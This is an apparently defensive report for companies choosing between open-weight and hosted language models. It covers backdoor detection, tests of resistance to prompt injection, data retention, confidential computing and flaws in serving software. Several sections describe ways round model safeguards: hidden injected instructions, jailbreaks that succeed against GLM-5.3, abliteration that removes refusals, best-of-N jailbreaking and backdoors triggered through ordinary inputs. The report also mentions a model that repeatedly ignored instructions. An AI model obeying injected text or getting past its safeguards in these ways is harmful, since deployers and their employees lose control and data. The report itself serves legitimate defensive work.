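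None of this is much use to a deployer with only API access. Microsoft states that its scanner does not work through an API. Another technique needs only the model's inputs and outputs. It starts with a question such as "How are you?" and repeatedly feeds the model's output back to it. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) reports that this exposed backdoors more reliably than repeating fixed prompts. However, the experiments used fine-tuned open-weight models, and an API supplier's filters or request limits could interfere with the technique.

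Detecting a backdoor when it activates may be easier than finding its trigger beforehand. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reviews experiments in which simple classifiers used a model's internal activity to detect that it was about to misbehave. They scored above 99% on a scale where guessing scores 50%, but the experiments used models that researchers had deliberately poisoned. Only a party that runs the model could use such a monitor.

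A positive scan is a good reason to reject a model, but a negative scan rules out only the simpler kinds of backdoor. Microsoft recommends using its scanner alongside other defences.

### Testing refusals and resistance to injection

Refusals and resistance to injection are easier to check than training data because the deployer can observe them. Independent evaluators have also published results for some open-weight models. The most active is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. For the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI staff downloaded the Chinese company's model and ran it on their own cloud servers.

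To test resistance to injection, they gave the model tools and a simulated workplace, then hid instructions in emails, calendar entries and documents. They selected the best of 31 publicly known attacks for each combination of four malicious tasks and three hiding places. None of the selected attacks succeeded against GLM-5.2. They then used software to develop new attacks against each model, but only for one task and one hiding place. GLM-5.2 resisted these attacks for longer than the other open-weight models, but not for as long as the closed American ones.

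In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when testers added a public jailbreak. But it never refused in ten longer tasks that involved building working exploits without any stated malicious purpose. A deployer that tests only openly malicious requests could therefore overestimate how often the model will refuse.

CAISI tested the open-weight models without added filters, as a self-hosting company might run them, but left the American suppliers' filters on. The comparison is useful for choosing between complete services, but it doesn't show whose training was better, because filters helped protect the closed models. CAISI also warns that Z.ai's own API might give different results. Z.ai had published no results for agent security or safeguards, so a deployer relying on its documentation would have had nothing to compare.

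Such findings go out of date quickly. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers at Anthropic used simple techniques to get past the new model's safeguards in 64% to 100% of attempts. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and it again compares a model with surrounding filters to one without them. The security firm Irregular also tested GLM-5.3, and AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the model repeatedly ignored instructions. This is a more direct concern for a deployer whose assistant has tools, because some limits on what the assistant may do are likely to be instructions.

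Irregular also found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 multi-stage cyberattacks at least once. This hacking ability mainly endangers other people's systems, but it also endangers the deployer's if an attacker takes control of an assistant that can reach the company network.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro and the removal of hacking material

A supplier can limit what a model is able to do, as well as what it agrees to do. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro, launched in October 2026. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material on cyberattacks from the training data, and that the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5% to 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had scored 33%.

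Unlike a host's classifiers, this control travels with the weights. A company that downloads Kimi K3.1 Pro gets the reduced ability without installing anything.

The effect was small, however. Removing the material reduced the score's rise from one model to the next by 9.5 points, about a sixth of the 57.5 points it would otherwise have been. The most likely explanation is that most of the ability came from general training in programming, which Moonshot did not want to remove. In addition, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with further training, and leaving material out of that further training cannot erase what Kimi K3 had already learned. In independent testing by CAISI, Kimi K3 had scored 32% on ExploitBench, a test of building exploits for a browser component, compared with 21% for GLM-5.2.

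Moonshot offered the new model through its API first and promised the weights by 4 November. Maier (2026) pointed out in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that nobody outside the company could check its figures until the weights were released. Anyone with the weights and the same test can check the 81%. Deployers have to take the 90.5% on trust, because it is for a version whose weights Moonshot did not release. They also have to trust Moonshot's list of what it removed. A deployer should also test the model on the work it needs it for, since OWASP warns that changes to training data can have unintended effects. For example, a security team might find that the model has become worse at defensive work.

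The gap between the API launch and the release of the weights also has a security purpose, because a supplier cannot recall weights that others have copied. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's results suggest that the delay did not make the model's safeguards hard to bypass.

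### What later fine-tuning undoes

Anyone with the weights can train a model further, and trained refusals are the easiest control to remove. Abliteration does this by suppressing the pattern of internal activity that goes with refusing. For this reason, CAISI treats its refusal results for GLM-5.2 as a lower bound on misuse. The House Homeland Security Committee and China Select Committee (2026) put the cost of stripping the safeguards from Z.ai's latest model at a few thousand dollars in computing. CTC Sentinel (2026) reports that Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, tested abliterated models and found almost no guardrails left.

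Restoring missing knowledge by fine-tuning should be harder than removing refusals, because the person doing the fine-tuning has to supply the knowledge. This may not be a great obstacle for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because the model still scores 81% and so has little to relearn, and public material on hacking is plentiful. Moonshot's two scores do not show how much training it would take to recover the lost 9.5 points.

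Backdoors can be more persistent than refusals. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which several kinds of safety training failed to remove backdoors, and training against attacks made them harder to detect. *Compositional Threat Analysis* adds that a specialised method did reduce backdoors without knowledge of the trigger, so removal is sometimes possible. But a deployer should not expect its own fine-tuning to remove them. Unlike someone removing refusals, a deployer trying to remove an unknown backdoor does not know what to look for or how to tell when it has worked.

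Many of the models on Hugging Face are well-known models that someone other than the original supplier has fine-tuned. The original supplier's test results do not apply to these versions, and whoever did the fine-tuning may have removed refusals or added a backdoor. The deployer has to check that person or company as a second supplier. The deployer should also repeat its refusal and injection tests after any fine-tuning of its own.

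### Trust in a model's origin

Deployers can't verify much of what a supplier did before release, so they may rely on the supplier's reputation or nationality instead. In a report published on 20 November 2026, the two House committees argue for relying on nationality. They had spent seven months examining how American companies use Chinese open-weight models. Their case studies were Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

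The chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, compare Chinese models to network equipment from Huawei and ZTE. Congress received a warning about that equipment in 2012, but carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and worked, and removing it later required a $5 billion programme. They consider a model worse in one respect, because others can adapt it, rename it and build it into further products, which makes its origin hard to trace. They also say the models' security properties "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that they recommend barring the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

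Research on backdoors supports the point about evaluations. A supplier that wanted to plant a backdoor would control all of training and could test the backdoor against every published scanner before release. But this is true of a supplier in any country, and the possibility is not evidence that a particular Chinese model contains a backdoor.

The report's comparison with network equipment overlooks the difference between using a supplier's weights and using its service. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on the machines of US-based providers, and the models handle about 80,000 customer interactions a day. Under that arrangement, Alibaba does not need to receive the conversations. Weights cannot send data anywhere unless the surrounding software gives them a way to, and Airbnb and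 its providers control that software.

Nationality is also a crude measure of quality. CAISI found GLM-5.2 more resistant to hijacking than the other Chinese models it tested, but test results for GLM-5.3, from the same company, were much less favourable. Web poisoning can affect any supplier that trains on public text. Several of the committees' concerns, such as subsidised prices and the copying of American models, are about trade policy and have little bearing on whether one company's HR assistant is secure. Airbnb's choice of whether to use Qwen does not affect hackers' access to GLM-5.3.

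Avoiding Chinese models also has drawbacks. The committees themselves conclude that the United States has no competitive open-weight alternative at the price and performance companies want. A deployer that switches to a closed American model can't scan the weights and has to send its data to an outside host. The new supplier may be easier to sue or audit, but the deployer will probably learn no more about the training data.

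A model's origin still deserves some weight when a government could compel the supplier and would have a reason to attack the deployer. A defence contractor has more reason to worry about this than a food delivery company. For most other deployers, the committees' most useful recommendation is to know what they are running. A deployer can record the base model of every component on its list and ask vendors of finished products which models those products contain.

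### When the supplier will not disclose

A deployer can interpret a refusal more easily if its questions are specific. A supplier may have good reasons to withhold its training data, but it can still say whether it screened all of the data, who could change the weights, and whether it ran its published tests with filters that the deployer will not receive. If the supplier refuses to answer, the choice between accepting the risk, adding protection and avoiding the supplier depends mainly on what the model could do in the worst case.

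Accepting the risk is reasonable when a failure would do little damage. Suppose the HR assistant only answers questions from the published leave policy and has no tools or access to personal records. A backdoor could make it give wrong or offensive answers, which would be embarrassing but recoverable.

If the assistant can read employees' records or file forms, the deployer needs protection that works even if the supplier's training was unsound. Such protection limits the damage but doesn't make the model more trustworthy. The deployer can put its own filter in front of a model that refuses too little. It can also restrict the model's permissions and have a person approve important actions, in case the model has a backdoor. OWASP classes triggering a poisoned model as an attack through the input. The trigger might arrive in a job applicant's CV, just as an injected instruction might, so restricted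 permissions and human approval work against both. For a coding assistant, an independent code analyser can catch some of the insecure code that a backdoor would produce.

Avoiding the model is the better choice when it could cause severe damage before anyone could intervene, as with an agent that administers a company's network without supervision. Switching to another model helps only if its supplier offers better evidence. If no supplier does, the deployer may have to give up the unsupervised agent.

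A decision to accept or compensate applies only to the version the deployer examined. The next version of GLM arrived within two months, so the deployer needs to know in advance which tests it will repeat and who can refuse an upgrade.

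## What passes to the supplier when it hosts the model

When a deployer uses a model through its supplier's API, the supplier runs the serving software and takes on the runtime controls around the model. This saves the deployer a good deal of work, but the deployer sends its inputs, in readable form, to machines it cannot inspect.

### The path of a request

When an employee asks the HR assistant how much parental leave she has left, the application sends the supplier a single request containing her question, the retrieved passages and the system prompt. Encryption protects the request in transit, and the supplier decrypts it on arrival. The supplier checks the API key, a secret string that identifies the deployer's account, and counts the request against the account's limit. A filter, often a small classifier, may examine the input before the model answers, and another may examine the answer.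 The supplier usually logs the request and the answer, searches the logs for signs of misuse and deletes the entries after a fixed period.

| Control | What the supplier does | What the customer can typically set |
|---|---|---|
| Authentication | Rejects requests without a valid key | Which of its programs hold a key |
| Rate limit | Caps the requests from each account | Lower limits in its own code |
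| Input filter | Blocks or diverts some requests | Strictness, with some suppliers; otherwise only what happens after a refusal |
| Serving | Loads the model and computes the answer | The model version and sometimes the region |
| Output filter | Withholds or cuts off some answers | As for the input filter |
| Logging | Stores inputs and answers | Which storage features it uses, and zero retention if the supplier approves |
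| Abuse monitoring | Looks for patterns across requests | Where the monitored data is stored, in some newer schemes |
| Deletion | Erases log entries on schedule | Earlier deletion of files and conversations it chose to store |

Authentication shows only that the sender has the key, so anyone who steals the deployer's key can pass it. The last three controls, on which suppliers differ most, determine how long the employee's question stays on someone else's machines.

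### Work the deployer no longer does

The deployer does not have to patch the serving software or buy graphics processors. CoSAI makes whoever serves a model responsible for securing the API, running the model in an isolated environment, checking the model's integrity when it loads and while it runs, and testing their own defences with simulated attacks. It makes the platform provider responsible for uptime and for telling customers about incidents. A supplier that serves the model on its own platform has both sets of duties.

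The deployer never has a copy of the weights, so it cannot lose one. It would still suffer if someone tampered with the supplier's copy, because an altered model could give bad answers to every customer at once. The deployer would have no file to check and could detect the tampering only through a change in the model's behaviour. The supplier also has to keep enough machines running, but if the service fails, the deployer's product fails too, unless the deployer has already tested a substitute.

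OWASP advises deployers to compare the risks fairly, because a supplier may protect its environment better than the deployer could protect its own. This is probably true for most small companies, but a bank with a large security team has less to gain from supplier hosting.

### Claude Fable 5 and its classifiers

The supplier also runs its own misuse filters, which mainly protect outsiders from the model's users. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released on 9 June 2026, had safety classifiers that its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, lacked, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*. These blocked requests in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported that in most cases the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 would answer instead. Anthropic expected this to affect fewer than 5% of sessions, according to iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class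 model for public use*.

In the API, the customer has to arrange the switch to another model, either by naming a fallback model in the request or by having its own software try again. If it does neither, the application receives the refusal. Anthropic returns this refusal as a successful response, with a field that gives the reason the model stopped. An application that checks only for errors would miss the refusal and might show the employee an empty message.

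Anthropic can loosen the classifiers but the customer cannot, a loss of control that Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* also points out. When Anthropic released Fable 5.1, it said that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions and that some users would see about 60% fewer for cybersecurity, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). Cuts this large suggest that the original classifiers had stopped many harmless requests, though Anthropic may also have accepted more risk. For example, the original classifiers could plausibly have stopped a laboratory's HR assistant from answering a pregnant employee who asked whether she could keep working with bacterial cultures.

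Because these classifiers are not part of the weights, they work only while Anthropic, or a cloud company acting with its agreement, runs the model. A thief who ran stolen weights elsewhere would have Fable's capabilities without the classifiers.

The classifiers also do not address much of the deployer's own risk. They target biology and hacking, so they aren't designed to catch a hidden instruction to email the salary list to a stranger. Some hosts filter more broadly. Microsoft builds a safety system into its Azure OpenAI Service and lists jailbreaks among the things such systems must catch. But the host's filter cannot determine which employee may see which salary.

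### Where the model runs

OWASP suggests that customers of an outside host ask where the model runs, how long the host keeps data, what it logs and monitors, and whether it trains on customers' inputs.

It can be hard to tell where the model runs. OWASP warns that a vendor's "private instance" may be a private API to a model on the vendor's shared machines. In that case, the data leaves the customer's environment in readable form.

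Choosing a region may also cover less than it seems to. OpenAI lets eligible customers store content in any of ten regions, but it guarantees to process requests in the chosen region only if that region is the United States, Europe or the United Arab Emirates. A British company that selects the United Kingdom may therefore have its requests processed abroad. Account details and usage statistics can leave the region whichever one the customer chooses. For its American and European addresses, OpenAI uses a subcontractor, Cloudflare, to decrypt incoming connections within the region, so Cloudflare's systems may handle the readable request before OpenAI's do.

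### How long suppliers keep the data

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and answers in abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to prevent harm. Google's *Abuse monitoring* lists a 55-day retention period for prompts, added context and answers sent through the Gemini API.

Anthropic normally deletes API inputs and outputs within 30 days. If its classifiers flag a conversation as violating its usage policy, it can keep the text for up to two years and the classifiers' scores for up to seven, according to Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?*. Anthropic could therefore keep an employee's medical question well past 30 days if the classifiers flagged it by mistake.

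Many business customers want zero data retention, under which the supplier agrees not to store prompts and answers once it has processed a request. At OpenAI this requires approval and has several exceptions:

- Some features exist to store data. Conversations, uploaded files and document indexes stay on OpenAI's machines until the customer deletes them, even with zero retention switched on. A deployer that keeps its HR documents in OpenAI's hosted index has to manage their deletion itself.
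- To avoid repeating work, OpenAI may cache encrypted intermediate results on the machines that run the model, for up to 24 hours.
- If a classifier flags an image as possible child sexual abuse material, OpenAI keeps it for manual review.
- Data that the model sends to another company's tool falls under that company's retention policy.
- OpenAI can withdraw zero retention from a particular customer for a particular model, with advance written notice.

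A court can also override a supplier's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US federal court hearing The New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, and the obligation lasted until September. OWASP therefore tells customers to ask whether any court has ordered the supplier to keep logs. According to OpenAI, the order did not affect API customers with zero data retention. Zero data retention protects customers better than scheduled deletion because the supplier has no logs to preserve, but a later order could be broader.

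### Logs as a safeguard against misuse

Suppliers have a security reason to keep logs, because some attacks are visible only across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker submits the same request in hundreds of slightly different wordings until one succeeds. A filter that examines each request separately and then discards it cannot detect this pattern. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports another example from an OpenAI executive, in which a user asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access in another.

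For this reason, Anthropic introduced a minimum retention period of 30 days with Fable 5, even for customers that previously had zero retention. The rule applies to all its "Covered Models", the models it considers capable enough to need extra safeguards. Anthropic expected the decision to be unpopular. Two months later, OpenAI announced that it would keep offering zero retention for its most advanced models. Anthropic has since given eligible customers a temporary option to use Fable without retention for their internal applications, according to Anthropic's *Covered Models*.

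OpenAI and Anthropic are both moving towards similar arrangements, in which the customer can keep the logs in cloud storage it controls and the supplier's software searches them for misuse. In OpenAI's version, Private Safety Processing, OpenAI staff see the category and severity of an alert but not the text, according to *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). Anthropic's version sends the alerts to the customer, whose staff decide what to do. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that companies in regulated industries asked for this because rules limit who may read some of their documents.

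These arrangements give some of the work back to the deployer, which has to secure the storage, manage the encryption keys and have someone read the alerts. OpenAI also makes customers with zero retention responsible for their users' compliance with its policies. The responsibility matrix then needs separate lines under "abuse monitoring" for running the detection software, storing the data and investigating alerts.

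The arrangements also change only where the logs are stored, so the employee's question still has to reach the supplier's machines in readable form before the model can answer it.

### Who reads the logs, and whether they become training data

Ordinary monitoring is mostly automatic, but people may review what it flags. Google allows authorised employees to assess flagged prompts and answers. Anthropic says that by default none of its staff can read retained conversations for Covered Models. A small group of approved reviewers can open flagged material, and the system records each access in a log they cannot alter. Customers can ask to see such records, and Anthropic offers eligible organisations access logs and customer-managed encryption keys.

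Customers worry that suppliers will train on their data, but the published terms are fairly reassuring. OpenAI has not trained on API data since 1 March 2023 unless the customer opts in, and Anthropic says it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission. OWASP agrees that most suppliers do not train on customers' inputs, and argues that secret use would come to light because there are ways to detect it. That seems too confident, because a model may learn from a confidential file without ever repeating a distinctive passage that would expose the training. A clear promise in the contract protects a deployer better than relying on detection.

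### Breaches and encrypted traffic

Stored conversations can leak through simple mistakes. In January 2025, the security firm Wiz found a DeepSeek database that anyone on the internet could open without a password. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including users' chats and secret keys. If DeepSeek had deleted its logs sooner, less data would have been exposed.

Retention terms for prompts do not cover account data. In November 2025, an attacker stole data from Mixpanel, a company that OpenAI used for web analytics on its developer platform. OpenAI said the attacker had obtained the names and email addresses of some API users, but no prompts, answers or API keys. Zero retention of prompts would not have prevented the theft. Such data is useful for phishing because it identifies people who may hold an organisation's API keys.

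Many APIs stream an answer in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the packets, so an eavesdropper can learn something without breaking into any system. Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes earlier work by Weiss and colleagues showing that packet sizes can reveal the length of each token. McDonald and Bar Or tested whether the packets also reveal the topic of a conversation. They trained classifiers to tell conversations about money laundering from ordinary ones using only packet sizes and timings, and tried this on 28 models from major suppliers.

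The attack worked well on most of them. The researchers also considered an observer looking for one conversation on the target topic among 10,000 others, where even a low rate of false alarms would normally produce far more false matches than real ones. For many models, the classifier could still be set to flag only conversations on that topic, while finding 5% to 20% of them.

Suppliers can add random padding, send several tokens at a time or insert dummy packets. McDonald and Bar Or found that each measure weakened the attack but none stopped it completely. A deployer can request the whole answer at once instead of streaming it, which removes most of the pattern but makes the employee wait. The risk is lower if all requests come from the company's server, because an outside observer cannot easily tell which employee sent each one. A self-hosted model produces similar patterns if it streams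 its answers over a network.

### What confidential computing can prove

Ordinary encryption protects data in storage and in transit, and confidential computing also protects it in use. The model runs inside a trusted execution environment, a part of the machine whose memory the hardware isolates and encrypts. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* explains that even an operator with full administrative access to the server should be unable to read what is inside. Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes such a service, which uses AMD and NVIDIA processors.

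Remote attestation lets the customer check which software the environment has loaded without relying on the operator's word. When the environment starts, the hardware computes a hash of that software, and the chip signs the hash with a key that the chip's manufacturer vouches for. The customer's software sends data only if the signature is valid and the hash matches the one it expects.

Successful attestation is good evidence that a genuine chip is running a particular program, but not that the program is safe. If the approved program copied every prompt to an outside log, attestation would still succeed. The customer therefore has to inspect the code, or rely on someone who has, and confirm that this code produces the expected hash. Attestation is also reliable only if the chip has no exploitable flaw and nobody has stolen its signing key.

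If the hash covers the weights, attestation can also show that the supplier has not replaced the model since the customer tested it, which an ordinary API cannot do. Attestation cannot show that the supplier trained the model on clean data, that the model will resist injected instructions, or that an eavesdropper learns nothing from packet sizes.

Misuse filters and monitoring must also run inside the protected environment, or the supplier must do without them. Updates are also difficult, because each new version of the software has a new hash that someone must review and approve. In the talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali, an engineer who leads OpenAI's work on private infrastructure, lists software updates, incidents and customers' appeals among the unsolved challenges. A supplier that fixes an urgent flaw cannot wait long for every customer to study the new code, so many customers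 will probably delegate this review.

### Updates and retirements

A deployer's tests apply to a particular model behind particular filters, and the supplier can change both. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, Fable 5.1 at the end of August and Fable 5.2 in November. A company that takes three months to approve a model would have found each version out of date by the time it finished.

Some suppliers let customers request a fixed version of a model, such as OpenAI's gpt-5.5-2026-04-23. This prevents an unannounced switch to newer weights, but the filters around the model are separate software, which the supplier may still change at any time. The deployer should therefore repeat a small set of tests on a schedule, even when the model's name has not changed. The tests should include harmless questions that a filter might block, as well as attacks.

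An upgrade can also change the terms of use. At launch, a customer with zero data retention had to accept 30 days of retention before moving from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5. Anthropic also removed the option to turn off the model's reasoning before it answers, so an application that relied on that setting needed new code. Whoever is responsible for privacy therefore has to be among those who approve an upgrade, even if the new model passes every security test.

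When a supplier retires a model it hosts, the deployer has to switch to another, even if it isn't ready, because it doesn't have the weights to run the old one itself. In 2025, Anthropic's policy was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The deployer has to choose a replacement, adapt its prompts and repeat its tests for refusals and prompt injection in that time. A deployer that needs longer should negotiate a longer notice period or keep a second model approved and ready to use.

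## What the deployer takes over by hosting the model itself

A deployer that runs a model from downloaded weights decides when to retire it, and can keep employees' questions on machines it controls. The deployer also takes over the runtime controls that an API supplier would have provided. This involves ten tasks, listed below roughly in the order a deployer meets them. Several can fail without any error message, so the deployer has to know what to look for.

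| Task | What it involves | How a failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| Choose a source | Downloading from the supplier's own account | The account name is slightly wrong, or nobody knows who prepared the file |
| Verify the file | Comparing its hash or signature with the supplier's | The hashes differ, but only if someone compares them |
| Use a safe format | Loading weights from a file that holds only data | The model will not load unless the deployer lets it run code from the download |
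| Isolate the server | Limiting who can reach it and what it can reach | A scan from outside finds it, or it connects to unfamiliar addresses |
| Require authentication | Rejecting requests without a credential | A test request without a key gets an answer |
| Patch | Installing fixes for the serving software | The installed version appears in a published warning |
| Limit resources | Capping the size and number of requests | Slow answers, memory errors, crashes |
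| Protect the loaded weights | Preventing changes to the model in use | The file's hash changes, or fixed test questions get new answers |
| Add safeguards | Filtering inputs and answers | Test attacks succeed, or employees report that harmless questions fail |
| Monitor | Keeping logs and having someone read them | News of an attack comes from outside the company |

### Getting the right file

Anyone can upload a model to a public repository under a name that resembles a famous one. The deployer should therefore download the model through a link on the supplier's own website, note the exact version and copy the file to internal storage. If its servers load that copy, a restart cannot bring in a newer upload that nobody has checked.

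Compression makes a model's source harder to establish. Quantisation compresses a model by storing each weight with fewer bits, so that it fits on cheaper hardware. In *Silent Brothers*, the security company SentinelOne found that 4-bit quantised formats made up 72% of the model versions it saw on publicly reachable servers. If someone other than the supplier compressed the model, the supplier's hash will not match the file and the supplier's test results may not hold for it. The deployer can establish the source by verifying the original weights and compressing them itself.

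A hash published on the same page as the file will reveal a damaged download, but an intruder who replaced the file could have replaced the hash too. A digital signature is stronger evidence that the file came from the supplier, because a forger would need the supplier's private key.

The model file's format matters because some formats can include code that runs when the file is loaded. Many older model files use one such format, Python's pickle. Newer formats such as safetensors hold only the model's numbers and a description of how to arrange them.

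A download often includes Python files next to the weights, and the serving software may run them. vLLM, a widely used serving program, has a setting that lets the deployer forbid this. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-4944*, vLLM ignored that setting for two types of model, one of them from the Kimi family. Another vLLM flaw, described in Cybersecurity Help's *SB2026012220* (2026), let an attacker's code run while the model was starting up. It is therefore sensible to load an unfamiliar model first on a test machine with no stored passwords or network connection.

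Attackers can use even a file that contains only data to exploit a program that doesn't check it properly. Cyera's *Bleeding Llama* (2026) describes such a flaw in Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own hardware. An attacker could upload a model file that declared far more data than it contained. Ollama would then read past the end of the data and save the contents of neighbouring memory as part of a new model. That memory might hold other users' questions, system prompts and secret keys. The attacker could then have Ollama send the new model to an outside server.

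### How many servers are open to the internet

Serving software often doesn't require a password by default. GitLab's *CVE-2026-22778* (2026) notes that a default vLLM installation has no authentication, and Cyera says the same of Ollama. Cyera also says other machines can reach Ollama by default, while SentinelOne says it accepts connections only from the machine it runs on until someone changes a setting. Both could be right about different ways of installing it. A deployer can check its own server by trying to connect from another machine.

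The Hacker News (2026) reported in January that SentinelOne and Censys had found 175,108 open Ollama servers in 130 countries over 293 days. That total is cumulative, and the researchers saw 36% of the servers only once. About 23,000 kept reappearing, which is a better estimate of how many were open at any one time.

*EU's exposed AI infrastructure* reports a similar number from a search on Shodan, an index of internet-connected devices, which returned over 25,000 Ollama servers in April 2026, up from 1,139 in September 2025. The author attributes some of the increase to better indexing. Such searches can also miss servers. Cisco's researchers, who made the September count, looked for each program's default ports and identifying text, so they could have missed servers with unusual settings. Cyera gives a figure of about 300,000 for May 2026 but doesn't explain its method.

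Many of these servers probably belong to hobbyists. By one of SentinelOne's classifications, 56% were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include home connections. The company considers tool calling the most serious risk, and 48% of the servers reported supporting it, though that doesn't show that anyone had connected a tool. If someone has connected a tool or a document index, an outsider may be able to get its contents just by asking the model.

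An open server will probably be noticed. Between February and June 2026, decoy servers run by Zenity Labs received tens of thousands of requests that only checked whether a model was running and which one. An attacker who finds an open server can use it to write spam, for example, while its owner pays for the electricity.

### Isolation and authentication

The serving software is safest on a private network where only the applications that use it can reach it. Each application should also have its own credential, so that the deployer can see which one sent a request and block it without stopping the others.

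Copying a project's example settings can undo this isolation. LMCache is an add-on that speeds up serving software by storing intermediate results. The Hacker News' *Unpatched Critical LMCache Flaw Lets Unauthenticated Attackers Run Code Remotely* (2026) reports that anyone able to reach LMCache's standalone server could run code on it with a single message. By default only the local machine can reach that server, but the project's example for running it on a cluster opens it to every network the machine is on. In the official container images, the attacker's code would have full administrative rights. JFrog, the company that found the flaw, warned that a firewall would reduce the danger but not remove it, because any machine still allowed to connect could attack.

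Other attacks arrive inside ordinary requests. LMDeploy, which serves models that can interpret images, used to fetch any image link in a request without checking where it led. Sysdig's *CVE-2026-33626* (2026) describes an attack on a decoy server running LMDeploy. In eight minutes, the attacker tried to make the server fetch cloud credentials from an internal address, contact two databases and connect to a machine outside the network. The vLLM flaw in GitLab's advisory was worse because an attacker could use a malicious video link to run code, and requiring an API key did not reliably prevent this.

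A private network does not stop such attacks if the application passes on links from its users. A deployer whose HR assistant does not need images or video can switch them off. Sysdig also recommends limiting the server's outgoing connections to the places where it stores models and logs, which makes a successful attack less useful to the attacker.

### Patching the serving software

The attack on LMDeploy came 12 hours and 31 minutes after the flaw appeared in GitHub's main list of advisories. Nobody had published attack code, but Sysdig believes the advisory contained enough detail to write some, perhaps with an AI model's help. The project's own page had carried the warning for three and a half days by then, so deployers who followed that page had more time. A company that patches once a month would have been far too late, although one attack on one decoy cannot establish how fast attackers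 usually are.

A fix is not always ready when a flaw becomes public. Orca Security gives the fixed version for the vLLM video flaw and says nobody had confirmed an attack. *vLLM Patches Unauth Memory DoS in 0.25.0* (Ferris, 2026) describes a flaw that let outsiders exhaust a server's memory. *Critical llama.cpp Flaw Lets Attackers Run Code on AI Servers* (Faisal, 2026) describes a flaw in an optional part of llama.cpp that spreads a model across several machines.

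| Software | What an attacker could do | Made public in 2026 | Fix | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM | Run code through a video link | 2 February | Version 0.14.1 | Orca Security |
| LMDeploy | Make the server contact internal addresses | 18 April | Version 0.12.3 | Sysdig |
| Ollama | Read other users' prompts from memory | 1 May | Proposed 65 days earlier | Cyera |
| LMCache | Run code with one message | 7 October | None that day | The Hacker News |
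| vLLM | Exhaust the server's memory | By 26 October | Released at least a month before that date | Ferris |
| llama.cpp | Run code on an exposed server | 26 November | Released two days earlier | Faisal |

An early fix is of little use if users don't know it matters. In February, Cyera's researcher told Ollama that users would not treat an update as urgent unless it was labelled as a security fix. The formal warning was not published until May, mostly because the researcher had trouble getting an official number for the flaw.

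*An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) covers the software packages that language-model projects depend on, including more than serving software. Developers fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure and 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days for the late fixes, and left 3.1% unfixed. The median time to fix a critical flaw was 15 days, which is a long time to leave a server running if attackers need only hours. The deployer therefore has to decide in advance who may shut the server down and what employees will use while it is down.

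In November 2026, an intruder breached NEAR AI, a company that rents out open-weight models. It runs them with SGLang, an open-source serving program that a self-hosting company might also choose. NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) says that the intruder used a flaw in SGLang to run code on one of the company's servers, and from there reached an internal system behind a discontinued chat product and took the account details of about 100 users. The intruder also took chat histories, settings and logs from 18 AI agents on an older system.

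Running the server inside a trusted execution environment did not help, because SGLang was inside it too, and the intruder could have read confidential requests as the server processed them.

NEAR AI reported the flaw to the SGLang project, which suggests that no public fix existed at the time of the attack. The Hacker News' *SGLang RCE Exploit Breaches NEAR AI, Steals Data From 18 Agents* (2026) adds that the company did not identify the flaw by number. A critical SGLang flaw had become public in October, according to OffSeq's *CVE-2026-111391* (2026), but nothing connects it to the breach. If the exploited flaw was new, prompt patching could not have kept the intruder out. Separating the server from old systems that were no longer needed would have protected the 100 users and the 18 agents.

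### Capacity and the loaded weights

A deployer that hosts the model on fixed hardware notices abuse when the assistant slows down or crashes. The usual defences limit the length of inputs and answers, the number of simultaneous requests and the time each request may take. These limits may not stop an attack that exploits a bug. Before version 0.30.0, for example, one malformed request could crash vLLM when it was connected to LMCache in a certain way. Automatic restarts shorten the outage, but an attacker can keep sending the request.

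The deployer needs to protect the weights in use from being altered or replaced. The program that answers questions does not normally need to change the model file, so the deployer can make the file read-only. The deployer can also check the file's hash at every start. Ollama requires particular care because the interface that answers questions also accepts new models and can send models to other servers, as Cyera's account shows. The deployer should block those functions for everyone except administrators.

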